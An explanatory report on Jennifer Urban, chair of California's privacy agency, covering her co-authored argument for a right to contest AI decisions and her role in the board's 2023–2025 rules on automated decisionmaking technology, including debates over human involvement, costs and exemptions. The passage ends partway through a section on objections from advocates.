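# Jennifer Urban's public remarks on regulating AI through privacy law

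## Urban's office and the law on automated decisions

Jennifer M. Urban is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and the first chair of the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the state's consumer privacy law and writes rules under it. Between 2023 and 2025 the agency, which also calls itself CalPrivacy, wrote rules for automated decisions, in which software determines whether someone gets a loan, an apartment or a job. The rules cover much of what people now call AI, but as privacy rules they apply to a system because it processes personal information, however simple or complex it is. Urban has discussed this approach both as a scholar and as a public official.

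Urban specializes in technology law. According to her CalPrivacy biography, she is a clinical professor at Berkeley's law school and directs policy initiatives at its Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic, where students do supervised legal work. She was the clinic's first fellow. She also practiced with the Venture Law Group in Silicon Valley and founded an intellectual property and technology clinic at the University of Southern California before returning to Berkeley. Her first degree was in biology, with a concentration in neurobiology and behavior. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed her to the agency's board in March 2021; Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Members Announced* (2021) dates the announcement of the first five members to March 17.

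Urban is still chairperson, according to the CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November 5 and 6, 2026. Of the five members on the attendance list in the July 24, 2025 transcript, the CPPA's *Meeting of the California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2025), only Urban, Drew Liebert and Alastair Mactaggart remain. Jill Hamer and Nicole Ozer now hold the other two seats.

### Proposition 24 and the agency

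The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) is the state's main privacy statute for businesses. It gives people rights over the personal information that companies hold on them, such as the right to have it deleted or to stop its sale. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters approved Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act, which amended the CCPA. *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, published by Californians for Consumer Privacy, shows what the measure deleted from the Civil Code and what it added. The additions included a right to correct inaccurate information, a right to limit the use of sensitive information, and the agency itself. Mactaggart, who founded Californians for Consumer Privacy and wrote the measure, takes part in the board's debates about what it requires.

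Lawyers in the state attorney general's office drafted the first CCPA regulations. The CPPA later took over the power to write regulations, and its *Laws and regulations* page dates the rulemaking on that transfer to April 2022.

The five board members make the final decisions. They vote on regulations and take positions on bills in the legislature, as they did on three in May 2026. They also choose the executive director. In March 2025 they picked Tom Kemp (CPPA, *California Privacy Protection Agency Names Tom Kemp as Executive Director*, 2025), who is now leaving, according to Smalley (*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026). In enforcement cases, the staff investigate and bring the case, and the board decides the outcome, according to CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* page.

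Staff lawyers do most of the presenting. At the November 2026 meeting, which Urban chaired, the general counsel and a senior privacy counsel presented the item on amending the regulations. A memo, draft or reply to a public comment issued in the agency's name is therefore weak evidence of what Urban thinks. Many sentences in the agency's formal replies to comments begin "The Agency disagrees," and none of them is a quotation from her.

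### The instruction on automated decisions

The agency's rules on automated decisions rest on one clause of the Civil Code, which the CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) reprint in full. The clause calls for regulations "governing access and opt-out rights" where a business uses automated decisionmaking technology, "including profiling." When a person makes an access request, asking how a business used the technology on them, the business's response must include "meaningful information about the logic involved in those decisionmaking processes" and a description of the likely outcome for that person.

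The instruction to issue regulations on automated decisions was section 1798.185(a)(16) in 2023 and is now section 1798.185(a)(15), so older and newer documents may cite it by different numbers. The renumbering probably came with the CCPA amendments that took effect on January 1, 2025, which the CPPA (2025) mentions in a draft of its final statement of reasons. A comment letter of February 19, 2025, in a file from the CPPA (2025), already cites the new number. The wording barely changed ("Issuing regulations" became "Issue regulations").

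The clause does not use the words "artificial intelligence." The agency's 2023 draft listed AI, along with machine learning and statistics, among the things a covered system might derive from. By July 2025 the agency had deleted its definition of AI as no longer necessary. A plain credit formula can therefore fall under the rules if it turns people down without anyone checking, while a very capable chatbot that makes no such decisions is outside the ADMT rules. Government bodies and many nonprofits are also outside them because the CCPA applies to businesses.

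The clause also doesn't mention a right to contest a decision. Access lets people find out how the technology worked on them, and opting out lets them refuse its use. Contesting a decision means challenging it after it is made, and someone has to consider the challenge. As chair, Urban was working from an instruction that omitted this right, though she had co-written a 2021 article about it.

In the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the definition of the right to delete cites a section of the statute devoted to deletion, while the definition of the right to opt out of automated decisions cites only the rulemaking clause and the agency's own regulations. The board therefore had to work out nearly all the detail of that right, including who has it and when, which is a large part of why members and commenters argued over how far the rulemaking clause reaches.

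### The terms, in one example

Suppose a large property company has software that scores people who apply for its apartments.

The software counts as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) if it processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decisionmaking. "Substantially replace" means that the company acts on the output without human involvement. Under the regulations, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The software is therefore ADMT if the company rejects everyone below a certain score without human review, or if a clerk clicks "confirm" on each rejection without reading the file. It is not ADMT if a leasing manager who understands the score considers it alongside the rest of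 the application and is free to decide differently.

The drafts were broader than the final rules. The 2023 draft covered software that only helped to "facilitate human decisionmaking." In the March 2024 version, the CPPA (2024) gave the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor, and the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) still covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision. So "ADMT" in Urban's remarks about those drafts includes many tools that the final rules don't cover.

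Profiling is the automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person, especially to analyze or predict things such as their health, finances, reliability or movements. Software that uses a rental applicant's bank records to predict that she will pay her rent late is profiling her. Under the final definition, profiling counts as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) only where it replaces or substantially replaces a human decision.

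A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Refusing the applicant an apartment based on her score counts, but showing her an advertisement or turning her away solely because no apartment is vacant does not. Most of the duties below apply only when a business uses ADMT to make a significant decision.

The company must give her a pre-use notice before it runs the software on her. In the notice, it must state the specific purpose in plain language. "We use software to score rental applications and reject low scores" might be specific enough, but "to make a significant decision" would not. The company must also explain her rights, how the software processes her information, and what happens to her application if she opts out. It may leave out trade secrets.

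The applicant can opt out by following a link in the notice. The company then has to decide on her application without the ADMT, perhaps by having a leasing agent read it. The company may not run the software on her if she opts out beforehand, and it has at most 15 business days to stop using it if she opts out later.

Human appeal comes in as an exception to the opt-out. The company may decline to offer an opt-out if it lets her appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. She might write to explain that the late payments on her record date from a hospital stay, and the reviewer has to consider that. This is the nearest the rules come to contestation, and a business can avoid providing it by offering the opt-out instead. (Some hiring, admissions and work-allocation decisions have exceptions of their own.)

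A risk assessment is a company's written comparison of the privacy risks and benefits of using personal information in a particular way. Here the company might weigh faster replies to applicants against the risk of wrongly rejecting people because of their bank records. The duty comes from a separate part of the statute, section 1798.185(a)(14)(B), which requires businesses to submit assessments to the agency regularly. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims writes in *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* that such assessments are common under European law and in other states but new to California.

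### The dates

In formal rulemaking, an agency publishes proposed rules, takes public comments and must answer them before adopting the rules. The ADMT rules went through nearly a year of public drafts before formal rulemaking began. The latest formal rulemaking began on December 4, 2026, when CalPrivacy (2026) proposed changes to the rules on opt-out preference signals, which visitors use to tell websites not to sell or share their information. Written comments are due by January 20, 2027, the day of the public hearing.

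- December 2023: the agency issues its first ADMT draft, ahead of a board meeting on December 8.
- March 8, 2024: a revised draft goes to the board.
- November 8, 2024: the board votes to send the proposal into formal rulemaking.
- November 22, 2024: date of the formal proposed text.
- July 24, 2025: the board approves the final text.
- September 23, 2025: the agency announces that the regulations are final.
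- January 1, 2026: the regulations take effect.
- January 1, 2027: businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply.

A yes vote in November 2024 meant that the proposed regulations were ready for public comment. A law firm's note, Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, describes it as a vote "to adopt" the regulations, though it adds that they were subject to additional rulemaking. The vote that adopted the rules came in July 2025, and it was unanimous, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025). The text is still not quite settled, since the agenda for November 6, 2026 included possible amendments to the sections on opting out of ADMT and on access to information about it.

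### What each kind of record can show

The 2021 article is the best source for Urban's reasons, since a law review article has room to explain them. But she wrote it with a co-author, and although both agreed to the text, readers can't tell which of them each idea came from. It was also published about two years before the agency's first ADMT draft, so it can't be read as a comment on the rules.

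The board transcripts record Urban arguing unscripted, in response to colleagues who disagree with her. An outside firm typed them up from audio, so some words may be misheard and some lines attributed to the wrong speaker. Because Urban presides, many of her lines just move the meeting along. For example, the transcript of November 8, 2024, from the CPPA (2024), opens with her welcoming everyone and giving the time. Even when she asks a staff lawyer a pointed question, she may only want the answer on the record, so it would be a mistake to treat every such question as a sign that she has doubts.

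Press releases give an institution's official position, and when they quote Urban, she is speaking for the institution. The December 2026 announcement on opt-out signals quotes no board member.

Urban's votes are the firmest evidence of what she accepted, but they reveal little about what she would have written on her own. The July 2025 rules covered cybersecurity audits, risk assessments, insurance companies and automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in a single rulemaking, so her yes vote doesn't show which parts she liked.

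The open-meeting law also limits what she can say at a meeting. The board may not substantially discuss, or act on, any matter that is not on the published agenda, except to decide whether to put it on the agenda of a later meeting. If a member of the public asks about facial recognition in shops during general comment, for example, Urban can't respond with her views. Her silence on an AI question at a board meeting may mean only that the question was not on the agenda. The board may also go into closed session to discuss personnel matters and to take legal advice on litigation.

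## Her article on contesting AI decisions, and her talks

Urban's main work on contestation is *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021), an article she wrote with Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado. They ask what rights of appeal people should have when AI makes a decision about them. In the article's abstract, they argue for an individual right to contest such decisions, "modeled on due process but adapted for the digital age." Due process is the legal tradition that a person facing a serious decision should get notice of it and a fair hearing. They are a bit more cautious in the introduction, where they find merit in the possibility of such a right.

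### The argument for an individual right

By 2021, US proposals for regulating algorithms had mostly converged on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban thought the proposals had largely ignored process for individuals. Audits and appeals catch different errors. An auditor who tests a lender's software on 10,000 past applications might find that it wrongly refuses 2 percent of creditworthy people, and the lender might then improve it. But the people already refused still wouldn't have their loans, and an auditor looking at averages may never learn that one of them shares a name with someone who went bankrupt. Kaminski and Urban would keep the audits. They say they are arguing "instead—or really, in addition" for an individual right to contest decisions.

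The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018, already combines duties on organizations with individual rights to notice, access, objection and, for certain automated decisions, contestation. Kaminski and Urban also point to Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which lets people request a review of AI decisions, and to a November 2020 recommendation from Canada's privacy commissioner. Forty countries had signed the Council of Europe's amended data protection convention, which contains a similar right, but only twelve had ratified it.

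Their first reason for the right is the rule of law, which has long included the ability to challenge decisions with significant effects. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), by researchers in Germany, cites the article for the further point that contesting a decision protects fairness, justice and consistency as well as procedure. Another reason is legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people accept decisions when they have had a say, the decision-maker is neutral, and they are treated respectfully and given an explanation they can follow.

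The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government, not private companies, so a right to contest a company's AI decisions would have to come from legislation. Kaminski and Urban support extending the right to companies because companies now use algorithms for decisions as serious as hiring, firing and lending. The law already requires companies to run dispute systems, so there is precedent for expecting them to hold something like a hearing. The article's case studies are all systems of this kind.

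Kaminski and Urban treat notice and transparency as preconditions of the right to contest AI decisions, because people can't challenge a decision they don't know about. In their view, a meaningful challenge is impossible where a company provides them badly or not at all. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations for US government systems, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) say the notice must tell people enough to understand how the system reached the decision and what they must present to contest it. California's privacy statute provides for much of this information but not for a right to challenge the decision.

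### Four types of contestation

Kaminski and Urban sort contestation into four types, based on how much of the procedure the law sets in advance and whether the law also provides grounds for winning.

Under a contestation *rule*, legislators or regulators spell out the details beforehand, such as what notice people get, how long they have to complain and how soon the company must respond. Under a contestation *standard*, the law merely gives people a right to contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may include the company itself. *Procedural* contestation gives people a process without necessarily linking it to any particular entitlement, while *substantive* contestation also specifies the grounds for a challenge. Applied to a refused loan, the four combinations might look like this:

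| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The applicant has 60 days to complain and the lender has 30 days to answer. | The same deadlines apply, and the lender must reverse any refusal that rests on another person's debts. |
| **Standard** | The applicant may contest the refusal. | The applicant may contest a refusal that rests on inaccurate or irrelevant information. |

A regulator can easily check whether a lender met a 30-day deadline, but a lender can meet every deadline and still reject every complaint. A standard can cover mistakes that no legislator foresaw, though the applicant may not learn what it entitles her to until a court interprets it. If the law gives her no substantive grounds for a challenge, she may get a prompt and courteous review from a lender that has no duty to change its decision.

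### Four existing systems

The article's four case studies illustrate these types. By the definitions above, the GDPR's right to contest is a procedural standard, and the EU's "right to be forgotten" is close to a substantive standard. US copyright takedowns and credit-card disputes both follow detailed rules. The credit-card law is more clearly substantive because it identifies particular errors that a cardholder can dispute.

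According to the law firm Covington (2025), the GDPR lets a company make a fully automated decision if a contract with the person requires it, legislation authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but it can largely choose how. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that meets this duty with a phone line where customers can ask a human to reconsider. A phone line is cheap, but the customer doesn't know how long an answer will take or what would count as a good argument. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) repeats Kaminski and Urban's complaint that the right to contest is "barely articulated."

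The right also applies only to "solely" automated decisions, and most automated systems supplement human judgment. *The European Union general data protection regulation* therefore predicts that the right will be little used, noting that the provision it replaced was a "dead letter." That prediction now looks too pessimistic, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score.

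**Copyright takedown.** Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a US website that hosts users' uploads can avoid liability for infringement by promptly removing material when a copyright owner complains, before anyone has heard from the uploader. The uploader can object, but the site then waits at least ten business days before putting the material back. Scale makes this worse. Pluralistic (2021), a blog, points out that YouTube receives 500 hours of video a minute, and argues that no number of moderators could properly evaluate 2,000 account deletions an hour. It concludes that a platform that wants its appeals to be as good as its removals has to remove less and do it more slowly. Automated decisions have the same imbalance, because software can refuse someone in a second and a person needs much longer to review the decision fairly.

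The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which covers credit-card disputes, is better because it gives both sides deadlines and protects the cardholder while she waits. Law360's *Unpacking the Increasingly Popular Fair Credit Billing Act* (2024) reports that plaintiffs, many of them without lawyers, like the law because it focuses on the procedure a creditor follows. An advantage of rules is that an ordinary person can tell when a company has broken one.

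Under the right to be forgotten, people in the EU can ask a search engine to remove links to certain information about them. These requests can be hard to judge, since a politician's past usually matters more to the public than a private citizen's. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) raises the problem of who should decide, and notes criticism that the Court of Justice failed to strike a fair balance between the rights involved. In practice the search company decides first, applying a vague test, and outsiders can't easily see how well it does so. WILMap, a Stanford project on the liability of online services, describes the process as something of a black box for the person who makes the request, and recommends standard procedural checks to limit mistaken or bad-faith removals.

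### A disputed charge and a refused loan

Suppose a woman's March card statement shows $240 for a jacket that never arrived. According to Redo's guide for merchants, *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*, she has 60 days from that statement to notify the bank that issued her card, and she doesn't have to contact the shop first. The bank must acknowledge her notice within 30 days. It then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Capital One's *What is the Fair Credit Billing Act (FCBA)?* adds that she must write a letter and that the dispute may not harm her credit score while the bank investigates. Finally, the bank corrects the bill or explains why it thinks the bill is right.

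Now suppose that software at the same bank refuses her a loan. Each step of the card procedure needs something extra:

- **Notice.** The card statement itself shows her the charge. A refusal letter would have to tell her that software made the decision and what information it used. (Federal credit law already entitles her to the lender's main reasons.)
- **Grounds.** She knows that the jacket didn't come. She may not know what went wrong with the loan. Landau and colleagues list several possibilities, including bad training data, software that doesn't reflect the applicable rules, and wrong or irrelevant facts about the individual. A law would have to say which of these count.
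- **Evidence.** A delivery record may settle the matter of the jacket. For the loan, the bank would have to reproduce the decision with the same inputs and the same version of the software, which means keeping old versions.
- **The reviewer.** In the card dispute the bank stands between a buyer and a shop. In the loan dispute it is reviewing its own decision.
- **The wait.** Ninety days is tolerable when her credit score is safe and the sum is $240. If the loan was for a house, someone else will have bought it by then.
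- **The remedy.** A bank can reverse a charge. A reviewer who finds an error in a loan decision might order only a fresh decision, since the applicant could still fail on other grounds.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. If the applicant finds a stranger's unpaid debt in her file, she has enough for a review. To overturn the refusal, she may also have to show that she would have got the loan without the debt, and only the bank can run that test. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* recommends.

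### Design advice

According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, Kaminski and Urban recommend a design with meaningful notice and explanation, an opportunity for human review, and a process for correcting wrong or unjust results. These elements depend on each other. Human review is useless to an applicant if the reviewer can't change the outcome, or if the applicant never learns that she can ask for a review.

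Later authors describe how an organization might do this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that a private company set up an appeal unit separate from the staff who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The company would also publish aggregate results so that outsiders could see whether appeals change decisions. Landau and colleagues want designers to consider contestability before deciding whether to automate, to test the appeal process on realistic cases, and to keep the option of abandoning the system if people can't effectively challenge it. Their advice concerns government programs, but a bank could follow most of it.

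### Objections and replies

One objection to letting people contest AI decisions is that appeals cost too much. Kaminski and Urban acknowledge that nobody knows how challenges would affect the savings expected from automation. The effect must depend heavily on volume. If 2 percent of people appeal and each review takes half an hour, a lender that refuses 10,000 people a year needs 100 hours of review, about two and a half weeks of one employee's time. A platform that deletes 2,000 accounts an hour needs twenty reviewers on duty at all hours. The objection is therefore serious for online content and fairly weak for loans, jobs and housing, at least if appeals stay that rare and simple.

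Kaminski and Urban accept that machine decisions can be inscrutable and that machine learning is likely to make them more so. Still, some challenges don't require an account of the model's inner workings. An applicant whose file includes a stranger's debt only needs to see the file. She is in a much worse position if the fault is in the model itself. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyzes submissions from Microsoft and others, reports warnings that individuals will struggle to challenge a system's design because many AI systems are complex and opaque. Landau and colleagues accept that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and that in some contexts government should not use them.

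Better explanation software alone won't solve this. Mike (2026), a legal scholar at Corvinus University of Budapest, concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for contestation under the GDPR but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* likewise argues that a company doesn't meet its duty just by supplying explanations. Both support the decision to treat explanation as a precondition of the right to contest, not a substitute for it.

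The best objection is probably that most people never complain. Landau and colleagues point out that a formal challenge can be confusing, involve burdensome paperwork and take time away from work or caregiving. They add that low-income people find it especially hard to contest government decisions, and that many of those affected can't afford a lawyer. An appeal system might mostly help people who were already good at dealing with institutions. Kaminski and Urban have a reply in the "in addition" of their abstract, because an audit can find errors that affect people who stay silent. But the reply works only if the audits happen. Although a high rate of appeals may reveal a faulty system, as Landau and colleagues observe, a low rate may just mean that people gave up.

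Kaminski has since taken up the problem without Urban. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, she and Malgieri call for recognizing several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right might let a tenants' organization challenge a scoring system on behalf of everyone the system affects, including people who would never file an appeal themselves.

Kaminski and Urban warn that a human reviewer may side with the machine. People with automation bias trust a machine's output too much, so they are biased against anyone who challenges it. This is a problem for the article's remedy, which includes human review. A separate appeal unit should make reviewers less inclined to defend their colleagues, but it does less to reduce their trust in a score. Publishing how often reviewers reverse the software's decisions would at least expose a unit that never does.

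### Her talks

In 2021 Urban gave a keynote at the Privacy + Security Forum, a conference for privacy professionals. Privacy Security Academy lists its title, "All About the New California Privacy Protection Agency," but provides no text, so the talk is no evidence of her views on AI. (The listing also prints a University of Pennsylvania professorship under her name, presumably another speaker's.)

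More of her remarks are on record from May 2024, when the California Privacy Protection Agency held public sessions on its draft ADMT rules in Los Angeles, Fresno and Sacramento. Urban opened the Fresno session on May 15, according to the agency's *Pre-Rulemaking Stakeholder Session* (2024) transcript. She called privacy and the use of personal information in ADMT "important issues that affect all Californians." She asked the audience to forgive the panel if it couldn't answer substantive questions, because the rules were still drafts and the agency takes positions only when the board votes. She also said that a board subcommittee began working on ADMT in fall 2021, when the agency had perhaps one or two employees.

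She made the same point in Sacramento on May 22, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's other *Pre-Rulemaking Stakeholder Session* (2024) transcript. Neither she nor Drew Liebert, the board member with her, could take a position before the full board did. "We are in listening mode," she told an audience that included illustrators, union representatives and business groups. She called their feedback crucial because the board had not yet decided anything.

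She didn't discuss contesting a decision or appealing to a human in either opening. She had just explained that she couldn't take positions, so her silence doesn't mean she had lost interest in the idea. The definitions and examples in the presentations, such as résumé screening and facial recognition, came from the agency's lawyers. Philip Laird, the general counsel, told both audiences that any opinions the lawyers expressed were their own and not necessarily those of any board member.

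The transcripts also need careful reading. The Sacramento transcript quotes Urban as saying of the draft rules, "They're not yet even informal rulemaking," but she almost certainly said "in formal." In the Fresno transcript, she appears to explain that the board has taken no position "because they are in formal rulemaking," moments after saying that they weren't.

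## Her votes and statements on costs, innovation and the final rules

The formal comment period closed in February 2025, and the agency had until November to submit final rules for approval. When the board met on April 4, it had to tell its staff what to change. Urban made several large concessions at that meeting and explained most of them, according to the transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025).

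### The pressure on the draft

The agency had heard from 626 commenters. Staff believed about 430 were part of a letter-writing campaign by consumers in favor of the ADMT rules. About 165 comments came from industry and 13 from civil society groups. Urban doubted that these counts were very informative. She wanted commenters to say specifically how a rule would affect them and to suggest wording, and she praised 56 labor and consumer groups for agreeing on a single letter.

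Mactaggart, who had been objecting to the drafts for over a year, moved to pause the work while staff reported on the legal challenges that business commenters had threatened. He accused the board of trying to "regulate AI through the back door of privacy." He cited the agency's estimates that the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, eliminate 98,000 jobs and reduce investment by $31 billion. Jeffrey Worthe, then a board member, suggested taking ADMT out of the rules.

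In reply, Urban disagreed with commenters who said the agency lacked authority, and said the draft already covered "a very limited universe compared to what the statute says." She said the board's job was to decide how far to use its authority to protect privacy rights while paying attention to "the effects on innovation and business." Members who thought the draft too broad could narrow it, but she warned that dropping ADMT entirely "would be an entirely new form of risk" because the statute requires rules on the subject.

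Urban also insisted that the board get its legal advice in confidence. She said debating the agency's legal weak points in public was "inviting litigation," and she didn't think avoiding every lawsuit was a sensible goal, since some would be frivolous. Staff agreed to provide the advice, and the board never voted on Mactaggart's motion.

Governor Newsom added to the pressure later that month by urging the agency in a letter to narrow the rules. The board had already agreed to the cuts on April 4, so his letter can't have caused them.

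### What the board cut

Urban suggested removing the term "artificial intelligence" from the part of the draft on risk assessments. She said that nobody on the board wanted to conflict with the work on AI in the legislature and the governor's office. She also thought the term was too vague to be useful: "AI is defined in, like, a million different ways." A computer science professor had recently told a conference she attended that he counts a regression on a spreadsheet as AI. Later in the meeting, she said that removing the term would not change the structure of the rules much.

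Cutting **behavioral advertising** from the draft rules was a bigger concession. A shop that profiled its own customers to target ads at them would have had to notify them, let them opt out, and carry out a risk assessment. Early in the meeting, Urban raised the idea of cutting these requirements to meet Mactaggart's concerns. She asked the staff whether the cut would leave profiling uncovered, given the statute's phrase "including profiling." They answered that the board could choose not to use that part of its authority for now. She then supported the cut, calling it "a big deal" and a question of "how far we want to extend this authority at this time." People kept their existing right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their information for advertising across websites.

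The board also removed **tools that only assist a human decision** from the rules. Civil society groups wanted the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to include these tools, while many business groups wanted it to cover only decisions made without any human oversight. Urban said "I'm good with it" of the definition the board settled on, which is based on European and Colorado rules and excludes a tool if a qualified person is genuinely involved in the decision.

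The board also agreed to delete insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods or services" from the list of significant decisions. Urban wanted more thought given to work. She had heard from gig workers who were "dropped entirely from the platform with no notice" and didn't know what information the decision was based on. She admitted she hadn't thought the problem through.

She also saw a case for telling people when a business trains AI on their data. Someone may be happy with a social media site, she said, but feel differently after learning that everything they post goes into "a big bucket to train AI." In April the board only narrowed the training provisions, but the adopted notice and opt-out duties apply only to significant decisions, so they don't cover her example.

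### What she defended and regretted

Urban's strongest objection was to limiting the rules to "solely" automated decisions. She described a health insurer that was required to have a doctor review each denied claim. One doctor signed off on 60,000 denials in a month, because software queued them and the doctor just checked a box. "I'm sorry, that is not meaningful human involvement," she said. In her view, the word "solely" "isn't just a loophole, it just obviates the entire point." She added that a person should probably be involved before a decision takes effect. Mactaggart agreed that the rules had to cover the doctor's case and said he and his colleagues had left "solely" out of Proposition 24 to avoid that loophole.

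They differed more over what counts as a privacy problem. Mactaggart thought that the main danger was information going somewhere its owner didn't expect, and that employment law should deal with how an app assigns deliveries. Urban had a broader view. "Who cares if something's creepy?" she asked. "What we care about is the effects on people." She said that using personal information to make decisions that violate civil rights was very much a privacy issue, and pointed out that courts had said so. These remarks are probably her clearest statement of why a privacy agency should regulate automated decisions. She accepted that other agencies and the legislature would also have work to do in these areas, and that the board should be judicious.

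One of Urban's regrets was that she sometimes had to write a rule when she wanted a standard, to use the terms of her 2021 article. Colorado can use broad terms such as "meaningful consideration," but California's administrative law requires more precise regulations. Urban valued that requirement but still found it "so frustrating" that the agency couldn't tell a business, "please do this reasonably."

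Urban also regretted the cost of the rules. She said that cybersecurity audits were by far the bulk of the estimated cost, and that she had looked into whether simpler requirements would make them cheaper. As far as she could tell, the expense came from having to do an audit at all, and perhaps from having to do it every year. "I wouldn't put 'annual' in the statute myself," she said, but voters had put it there.

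This is a good answer to anyone who blames the $3.5 billion on AI rules. Risk assessments also accounted for little of it. Staff estimated their direct cost at $207 million in the first year, about 6 percent of the total. The same answer is a weaker defense of the package as a whole. Mactaggart replied that the statute tells the agency to consider a business's size and complexity, so the agency could treat small firms differently. The final rules do so to some extent. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, businesses making over $100 million must certify their first audits by April 2028, while those making less than $50 million have until April 2030.

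All of these estimates were shaky. Worthe complained that a letter from the state's Department of Finance gave a range from a $30 billion loss to a $280 billion gain for the state's economy. He wanted to know what a firm of 10, 100 or 1,000 people would pay. Urban agreed that the economists should at least separate types of business, since a multinational that has followed European law for years faces different costs from a firm new to such rules. The $3.5 billion estimate also applies to the draft before the board narrowed it, so it isn't the cost of the adopted rules.

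### The votes and the September statement

The board made its April decisions by consensus, and staff then prepared a revised text for the May 1 meeting. At the start of that meeting, the new executive director, Tom Kemp, spoke of balancing "the most robust privacy protections" with innovation (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). On July 24 he told the board that the rules would set the "gold standard" even after the recent changes (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Urban and the other four members voted for the final text that day.

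Urban commented publicly on the final rules in September, when the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them. In the California Privacy Protection Agency announcement, she said that Californians still had stronger privacy protections than people in any other state, and that the rules took account of "the realities of business implementation." Her first point is close to Kemp's language, and because it compares California with other states, it could be true even if the rules are much weaker than the ones she started with. The second fits what she had said in April about weighing the effects on business.

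### A refused loan under the adopted rules

Most personal loans are a bad example of a significant decision under California's ADMT rules. Philip Laird, the general counsel, told the board in April that information about things like credit cards and bank accounts is almost entirely subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and the CCPA exempts it. Information governed by the federal law on credit reports is also largely exempt. Someone whose bank refuses her a car loan may therefore have no rights under the ADMT rules.

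The federal financial law covers products for personal, family or household use, so a business loan is a better example. Suppose a self-employed florist applies to a large online lender for a $20,000 loan to buy a delivery van. A program scores her application using her address, her sales and her past dealings with the lender. It rejects any application that scores under 600, and hers scores 540. No employee looks at her file. The program is ADMT because it processes her personal information and replaces a human decision, and refusing her the loan is a significant decision.

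The lender would tell her in its pre-use notice that it uses a program to decide on business loans, what kinds of information affect the score, and how it would handle her application if she opted out.

If a florist applying for a loan opts out of having a program assess her, a loan officer might read her file instead, and can still refuse her. If she doesn't opt out and the program rejects her, she can ask how it used her information and what result it produced. She might then discover that the lender has mixed up her payment record with another florist's.

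Her options for dealing with the mistake depend on whether the lender chose to offer her the opt-out or an appeal. If it offered the opt-out, it doesn't have to offer an appeal. She can use her separate CCPA right to have the record corrected, but that doesn't require the lender to reconsider the loan. If the lender offered an appeal instead, she can send in her real payment record, and a person who understands the score and has the power to change the decision must consider it.

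Now change one fact. A trained loan officer reviews every score together with the rest of the application, and is free to approve someone with 540. The program is no longer ADMT, and the florist loses all of these rights:

| | Program decides, lender offers opt-out | Program decides, lender offers appeal | Trained employee reviews each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |
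| Right to refuse the program | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation on request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone must consider her reply | No | Yes | No |

The lender's use of the ADMT also no longer requires a risk assessment, though another activity, such as selling her information, may.

Laird told the board about this effect in April, saying that having a qualified person involved "gets you out of this entire regulatory scheme," and Urban declared a consensus soon afterwards. A careful loan officer may notice that the payment record looks wrong, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption, but the officer doesn't have to ask the florist about it. If the lender has that employee review her file before the decision instead of hearing her appeal afterwards, the employee no longer has to consider anything she sends, and the florist can lose her only chance to answer.

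A free-standing right to contest could avoid this by applying to the refusal itself. The florist could send in her real payment record whether a program or a loan officer had turned her down, and whether or not the lender had offered an opt-out. The lender would still need to tell her that a score was involved. The lack of such a right is the largest gap between the rules Urban voted for and what she had argued for in 2021, though the statute she was implementing mentions only access and opting out.

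### Objections from both sides

Labor and consumer advocates had warned about this in April. Swati Chintala of TechEquity, an advocacy group, cited Urban's story of the insurance doctors, who she said spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Chintala feared that a business could escape the rules by pointing to such token involvement. Mishal Khan, speaking for the director of the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, asked the board to broaden the definition of ADMT because employers rely on these tools to very different degrees.

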